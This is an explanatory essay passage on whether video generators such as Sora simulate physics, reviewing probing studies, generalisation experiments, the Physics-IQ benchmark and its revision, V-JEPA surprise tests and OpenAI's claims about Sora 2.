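Much of the dispute comes from using "world simulator" in two senses, which the philosopher Raphaël Millière separated in his essay *Are Video Generation Models World Simulators?* (2024). In the strong sense, a world simulator internally simulates how a scene unfolds and conditions its output on the result. Ullman and colleagues propose something like this for people, whose intuitions about physics may come from a mental counterpart of a game engine. In the weak sense, a system only needs internal representations of scene properties, such as depth or position, that affect its output.

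Because Sora generates a whole clip at once, its method gives little reason to expect it to be a world simulator in the strong sense. The network's layers could still carry out something like a forward simulation, but nobody has shown that they do.

There is evidence for the weak sense from other systems. In *Emergent World Representations*, Kenneth Li and colleagues (2023) trained a small GPT-style network, known as Othello-GPT, on lists of moves from the board game Othello. The network was trained only to predict the next move and was never given the board or the rules. The researchers then trained a probe, a small classifier that takes a network's internal activity as input, to identify what was on each square. The probe was wrong less than 2 per cent of the time, compared with about a quarter of the time for an untrained network. When the researchers altered the internal activity so that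 a disc appeared to have changed colour, the network's predicted moves changed to suit the new board, which showed that the network was using the information.

Yida Chen, Fernanda Viégas and Martin Wattenberg (2023), in *Beyond Surface Statistics*, did something similar with Stable Diffusion, an image generator that removes noise from compressed images much as Sora does from compressed video. Although the model had been given no information about depth, a simple probe could recover how near or far each part of the scene was when a person would still see mostly noise in the image. The researchers could also move the main object in the finished picture by editing the network's internal representation of the foreground's position.

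Stable Diffusion was notorious at the time for drawing mangled hands. So a network can represent the layout of a scene, use that representation, and still make absurd mistakes, which is a serious problem for Marcus's unstated premise. But the result doesn't automatically carry over to Sora. Depth in a still image is much easier to represent than a person who is out of sight, and Othello has only 64 squares and exact rules.

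The disappearance of the man in the tan shirt has different implications under the two senses. If Sora had run the scene forward with him in it and made the clip follow the result, he would have come out on the other side or stayed hidden for a visible reason. His disappearance is good evidence that no reliable simulation governed that part of the clip. A bad simulation could also have lost him, but a simulator with that flaw would be little use for OpenAI's purposes.

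The clip shows much less under the weak sense. Sora hid the man correctly as he passed behind his colleague, which is consistent with some representation of who was nearer, but familiarity with similar footage could produce the same effect. The video would look the same whether the network never represented him as still being there, represented him too faintly to affect the later patches, or represented him but some other tendency, such as keeping the background smooth, outweighed that representation.

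To tell them apart, a researcher would have to train a probe on many clips of people passing behind things and test whether it could locate the hidden person from the network's activity. If it could, the researcher would then strengthen that signal in the archaeologists' clip and see whether the man reappears.

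## What later tests and later models showed

Outside researchers could not run that experiment on Sora because they had no access to its network. They found other ways to take measurements instead of relying on selected clips, starting with models small enough for the researchers to train.

### Balls inside and outside the training range

In *How Far is Video Generation from World Model* (2024), Kang, Yue and colleagues made all their training data themselves, so they knew exactly what it contained. They used a physics engine to produce simple two-dimensional videos of balls that roll at constant speed, collide or fall in an arc, then trained diffusion transformers on these videos from scratch. The models followed Sora's published design but were not Sora, and the largest had only 456 million parameters.

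Each model received the first three frames of a video, enough to work out a ball's speed, and generated the rest. Software then measured the ball's speed in the generated frames and compared it with the true speed. For rolling balls with sizes and speeds within the training range, a 310-million-parameter model trained on 3 million videos had an average error of 0.012, which is almost perfect because the software's own measuring error was 0.010. Outside that range, the same model's error was 0.427, about 35 times as large.

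Larger models and datasets helped only inside the range, where the smallest model trained on the smallest dataset had an error of 0.022. Outside it, a mid-sized model's error fell from 0.433 with 30,000 videos to 0.328 with 300,000, then rose to 0.358 with 3 million. The 456-million-parameter model did no better.

The result was different for new combinations of familiar objects, where abnormal videos became less common as training covered more combinations. In a second simulated world, each video showed four of eight kinds of object, such as jars, bars and balls, falling and colliding. Kang and colleagues kept ten of the 70 possible combinations for testing. People judged 67 per cent of the largest model's videos of these unseen combinations physically abnormal when it had trained on six combinations, 18 per cent when it had trained on 30, and 10 per cent when it had trained on 60. For a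 smaller model trained on the same 60, the figure was 24 per cent. Each added combination also brought 100,000 more videos, so the experiment does not cleanly separate the effects of variety and quantity, although the researchers recommend variety.

They call the models' behaviour outside the training range "case-based", meaning that a model imitates the most similar training example instead of applying a rule. In one experiment, they trained a model on balls moving left and right at speeds between 2.5 and 4, then gave it the first three frames of a slower ball rolling to the right. In the video it generated, the ball sometimes turned round and went left, whereas a model that had learned the law of inertia would have kept it rolling to the right at the same speed. A slow ball hardly moves in three frames, so those frames may have looked much like the opening of a video in which the ball rolls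 left.

The models also prioritized some properties over others. After training on red balls and blue squares, a model shown a blue ball turned it into a blue square. This happened in all 1,400 tests in which colour and shape conflicted. Shape had the lowest priority, behind colour, size and speed. Kang and colleagues suggest that this may explain why larger video models have trouble preserving shapes. The plastic chair in Sora's desert clip would fit that explanation, though nobody has tested that idea on Sora.

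The Decoder's *AI video generators like OpenAI's Sora don't grasp basic physics, study finds* names Sora in its headline, which goes further than the experiments. The errors in Sora's clips may have more in common with the second experiment than the first, because wolf pups, gravel roads and people walking behind one another are all common in ordinary footage, and more data helped with new combinations of familiar things. But a tenth of the videos were still wrong after training on 60 of 70 combinations, and the real world has vastly more than 70. Bingyi Kang wrote on social media that an "overfitted world model" was possible for a specific scenario with good enough data coverage. Such a model might suit a robot in one warehouse, but it would fall well short of a general-purpose simulator.

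### Filmed experiments as the answer key

*Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (Motamed, Culp and colleagues, 2025) tested Sora itself on a new benchmark called Physics-IQ. The researchers filmed 66 physical experiments, each twice from three angles. In one, a row of dominoes falls with a rubber duck standing in the middle. A video model receives the beginning of the film and a description of the scene that does not reveal the outcome, and generates the next five seconds.

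Software then compares where things move in the real and generated videos:

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{|M_{\text{real}} \cap M_{\text{gen}}|}{|M_{\text{real}} \cup M_{\text{gen}}|}$$

Here *M* is the set of places in the frame where something moves. In the domino film, the real dominoes beyond the duck stay up, so movement there would lower the overlap. Two other measures account for when and how much things move, and a fourth compares the pixels directly. The combined score is 100 for a second real take of the same experiment.

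Sora scored 10.0, the lowest of eight entries. The best, Google's VideoPoet, scored 29.5. Part of that gap comes from the set-up, because VideoPoet could use several frames while Sora accepted only one, and a still image does not show how fast a ball is rolling. Given a single image, VideoPoet scored 20.3, and the best single-image entry, Runway Gen 3, scored 22.8. Sora also kept cutting to new shots although the prompts asked for a fixed camera. Motamed and colleagues expected its score to "improve substantially" if a later version followed that instruction.

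Motamed and colleagues also measured realism, by showing Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro a real video and a generated one and asking it to pick the generated one. It succeeded with only 55.6 per cent of Sora's videos, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing, compared with 86.9 per cent for one version of Google's Lumiere. Sora's videos were the most realistic and the least physically accurate. Across the eight entries, they found no significant correlation between realism and physical accuracy (r = −0.46, p = 0.249). Eight entries are too few to establish that the two are unrelated, but the result is still a reason not to infer correct physics from realistic foam, as Jim Fan had done with the pirate ships.

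### Faults in the benchmark

In *Physics-IQ Verified*, Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026) reviewed the 198 films used for scoring, with two of the original researchers as advisers. They found unclear prompts for 69 films and movement unrelated to the experiment in 59. One prompt described a paintbrush on a rotating platform, but only the brush turned. The original scoring formula also gave some experiments more weight than others. Rädsch and colleagues rewrote the prompts to suit each model, removed the unrelated movement from the reference films and weighted every experiment equally.

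They tested six newer models, including Sora 2, both ways. The two rankings were only moderately similar (a Kendall correlation of 0.46, where 1 means the same order). Wan 2.2, an open model from China, fell from first to third. Sora 2 rose from last to fifth, and its score more than doubled.

| Model and date of test | Original prompts and scoring | Revised benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Sora, first Physics-IQ study | 10.0 | not tested |
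| Sora 2, October 2025 | 42.8 | not tested with new prompts |
| Sora 2, December 2025 | 13.5 | 25.8 |
| Sora 2, April 2026 | 12.7 | 26.5 |

Nearly all of the April improvement came from the prompts. Under the original scoring, new prompts alone raised Sora 2's score from 12.7 to 25.3, largely because the camera moved less. The 12.7 therefore partly measured how badly Sora 2 followed camera instructions, and the first Sora's 10.0 probably has the same flaw.

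In October, soon after Sora 2's launch, Rädsch and colleagues made a single run that scored more than three times as high as the later runs with the same prompts. They confirmed the drop, but its cause is unclear. Sora 2 scored either slightly higher than Sora or about four times as high, depending on the date, so these scores are a poor measure of OpenAI's progress.

Other systems have improved more. Rädsch and colleagues cite a record of 62.6 under the original scoring, more than double the best result in the first study. The record came from research that used a latent world model, the kind of system LeCun favours, to guide a video generator. The two approaches may therefore be more useful together than the 2024 argument suggested.

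*Apple-π* (2026) tested 11 newer models, though not Sora 2, on 400 mechanics problems. The first frame of each problem labels quantities such as mass and initial speed. A model has to read the labels, choose the right physical law, predict the state at a given moment, and then generate the whole motion. ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 scored highest among the video models, averaging 0.473 out of 1, and Google's Veo 3.1 scored 0.313.

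Those averages include skills that have little to do with the dispute over Sora, such as writing a formula legibly on the screen. The relevant skill is generating the motion, which was also the hardest for the strongest video models. Seedance scored 0.315 on it and Veo scored 0.160. Two image models that can also interpret pictures, GPT Image 2 and Nano Banana 2, scored about 0.7 overall but only about 0.4 on motion, for which they had to produce just a few still frames.

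### Measuring surprise

All these tests require a model to draw the answer, which was also a problem with Marcus's comparison between Sora and infants. In *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, Garrido, Ballas, LeCun and colleagues (2025) gave V-JEPA a test much closer to the one used with infants.

V-JEPA predicts the features of upcoming video frames from the frames before them. The researchers then encode the real frames and measure the distance between the predicted and actual features, which they call "surprise". The test uses pairs of nearly identical videos, one of which contains an impossible event, such as a ball that rolls behind a screen and never comes out. V-JEPA passes if the impossible video produces more surprise.

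V-JEPA passed for 98 per cent of the pairs in IntPhys, a set of simulated scenes, where guessing would give 50 per cent. It passed for 66 per cent in GRASP and 62 per cent in InfLevel, two other sets. VideoMAEv2, which predicts missing pixels, did only marginally better than untrained networks, as did Qwen2-VL and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which answer in text. A version of V-JEPA trained on just 128 hours of video still scored above chance.

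V-JEPA did well on object permanence, the ability Marcus had found missing in Sora. A smaller version averaged 85.7 per cent on the IntPhys pairs that test it, against 51.4 per cent for untrained networks. On solidity and collisions, Garrido and colleagues found no significant gain from training.

The Decoder's *Well, it looks like Meta's Yann LeCun may have been right* presented the experiment as a challenge to approaches like Sora's. The experiment supports LeCun's view that predicting features is a good way to learn about objects. It is weaker evidence against Sora because the only pixel predictor in the comparison was VideoMAEv2, which fills in hidden parts of a video and, unlike Sora, is not a diffusion model. VideoMAEv2 had also trained on different data. Garrido and colleagues say that their results do not rule out intuitive physics in pixel-prediction models.

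The 98 per cent result also came from a fairly easy test. *IntPhys 2* (2025) covers permanence, solidity and related principles in more complex simulated scenes. Most models tested on it performed at chance, while people were nearly perfect.

Researchers can run a similar test on diffusion models without generating any video. They add noise to an existing video and measure how badly the model estimates that noise. A larger error means the model assigns the video a lower probability. *LikePhys* (2025) applied this method to pairs of possible and impossible videos in twelve scenarios. The models struggled with complex and chaotic motion, but larger ones did clearly better.

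*YoCausal* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) used 1,232 real videos, each played forwards and backwards. A model gets a pair right if its error is larger on the reversed version. The best of 13 open models was right 58.9 per cent of the time, compared with 79.1 per cent for people. On the films of physical experiments alone, Wan 2.2's largest version scored 77.3 per cent and people scored 91.7 per cent. Sora could not be tested because the method needs access to the model's neural network.

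A model might detect reversed footage just from the usual direction of motion, such as smoke rising or people walking forwards. Xie and colleagues therefore compared videos in which one event visibly causes another with videos in which none does. People did 8.7 points better on the first kind, and the largest gain by any model was 5.9 points. A small version of LTX-Video, the model with the best overall score, did no better on the first kind, so it probably relied on the usual direction of motion.

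*A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) raises another doubt, that a model may make an apple fall only because it was prompted to. Xie and colleagues tested three models with empty prompts, and the models' scores fell by less than 2.5 points. Larger and newer models tended to rank higher when both measures were combined, which is consistent with OpenAI's forecast.

### Physical quantities inside the networks

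*The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) describes simple probes, similar to those in the Othello research, that use an open video model's internal activity to classify videos as physically plausible or not. Probes on small versions of Wan, CogVideoX and LTX were as accurate as probes on dedicated video encoders such as V-JEPA, and often more so. This counts against the idea that learning to generate video leaves a network with poorer information about physics. However, the probes were trained on labelled examples, whereas V-JEPA scored 98 per cent on IntPhys without any.

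*Does Physics Live in the Activations?* (2026) used probes to look for quantities including speed, direction, momentum and gravitational acceleration in Wan 2.1, CogVideoX-1.5 and Open-Sora 2.0 (an open project, not an OpenAI model). The probes still partly worked when the background, the viewpoint or the shape and number of objects changed, so they were detecting more than the appearance of the scenes they were trained on.

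*Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate* (2026) notes that a linear probe's success does not prove that a network uses the information the probe finds. In *Seeking Physics in Diffusion Noise*, Tang, Zhong and Ding (2026) found that plausible and implausible videos were partly separable in a network's middle layers, even while the videos were still very noisy. They trained a small checker on that signal and used it to guide the removal of noise. This substantially improved physical consistency in CogVideoX-5B without retraining the video model.

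The network therefore held information about physics that ordinary generation did not fully use. This makes it more credible that the archaeologist may have vanished because Sora's representation of him was too weak to affect the later patches. That explanation is still a guess, since these experiments used other models and did not search for a hidden person.

### OpenAI's later models

OpenAI still acknowledged the errors when it opened Sora to paying customers in December 2024, warning that the model often generated unrealistic physics and struggled with complex actions over long durations. Marcus had predicted ten months earlier that the glitches would last.

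In September 2025 OpenAI introduced Sora 2 and was blunter about earlier video models, saying they would "morph objects and deform reality" to carry out a prompt. In its example, when a basketball player misses a shot, an older model might show the ball jumping into the hoop anyway, while Sora 2 would show it bouncing off the backboard. OpenAI added that Sora 2's remaining mistakes often appear to be those of an agent the model is simulating, which would make a missed shot an accurate depiction of a player's error.

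The argument is reasonable for the missed shot, but it could excuse almost any error if nobody says in advance which errors count. A fair test would separate the player's mistakes from errors in the simulated physics. Researchers could generate hundreds of missed shots and check whether the ball, after leaving the player's hand, follows a proper arc and remains a single ball. They could also replace the player with a machine that throws the same way every time, which should remove most of the errors if OpenAI is right. Physics-IQ already includes scenes without an agent, such as the falling dominoes. Sora 2 did poorly on the benchmark in 2026, partly because its camera wandered.

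OpenAI ended Sora as a product in 2026, while the team continued "world simulation research" for robotics. Companies drop products for many reasons, so the closure is not evidence about how well Sora simulated physics. The robotics work is more relevant to LeCun's objection, because a robot has to predict the effects of its own actions. Google DeepMind's Genie models, unlike Sora, respond to a user's actions as they generate a scene.

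### Marcus's prediction and OpenAI's

Marcus was right that the errors would outlast the first Sora. Sora 2 still made them, and the best video models of 2026 scored well below people or real footage on every benchmark described here. His claim that more data would not help has held up less well. In Kang and colleagues' experiment, broader data cut the share of abnormal videos from 67 to 10 per cent with the same type of model.

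That experiment, *LikePhys* and *YoCausal* all support OpenAI's prediction that scale would reduce the errors. Its larger forecast, that scaling leads to general-purpose simulators of the physical world, has not yet come true. The best evidence against it is the test with a ball outside the training range, where 100 times as much data made little difference. OpenAI could answer that results from a model with at most 456 million parameters, trained only on coloured shapes, are weak evidence about a much larger one trained on varied footage. To find out, it would have to run the same kind of test on its own models, using events it knows are absent from their training data.
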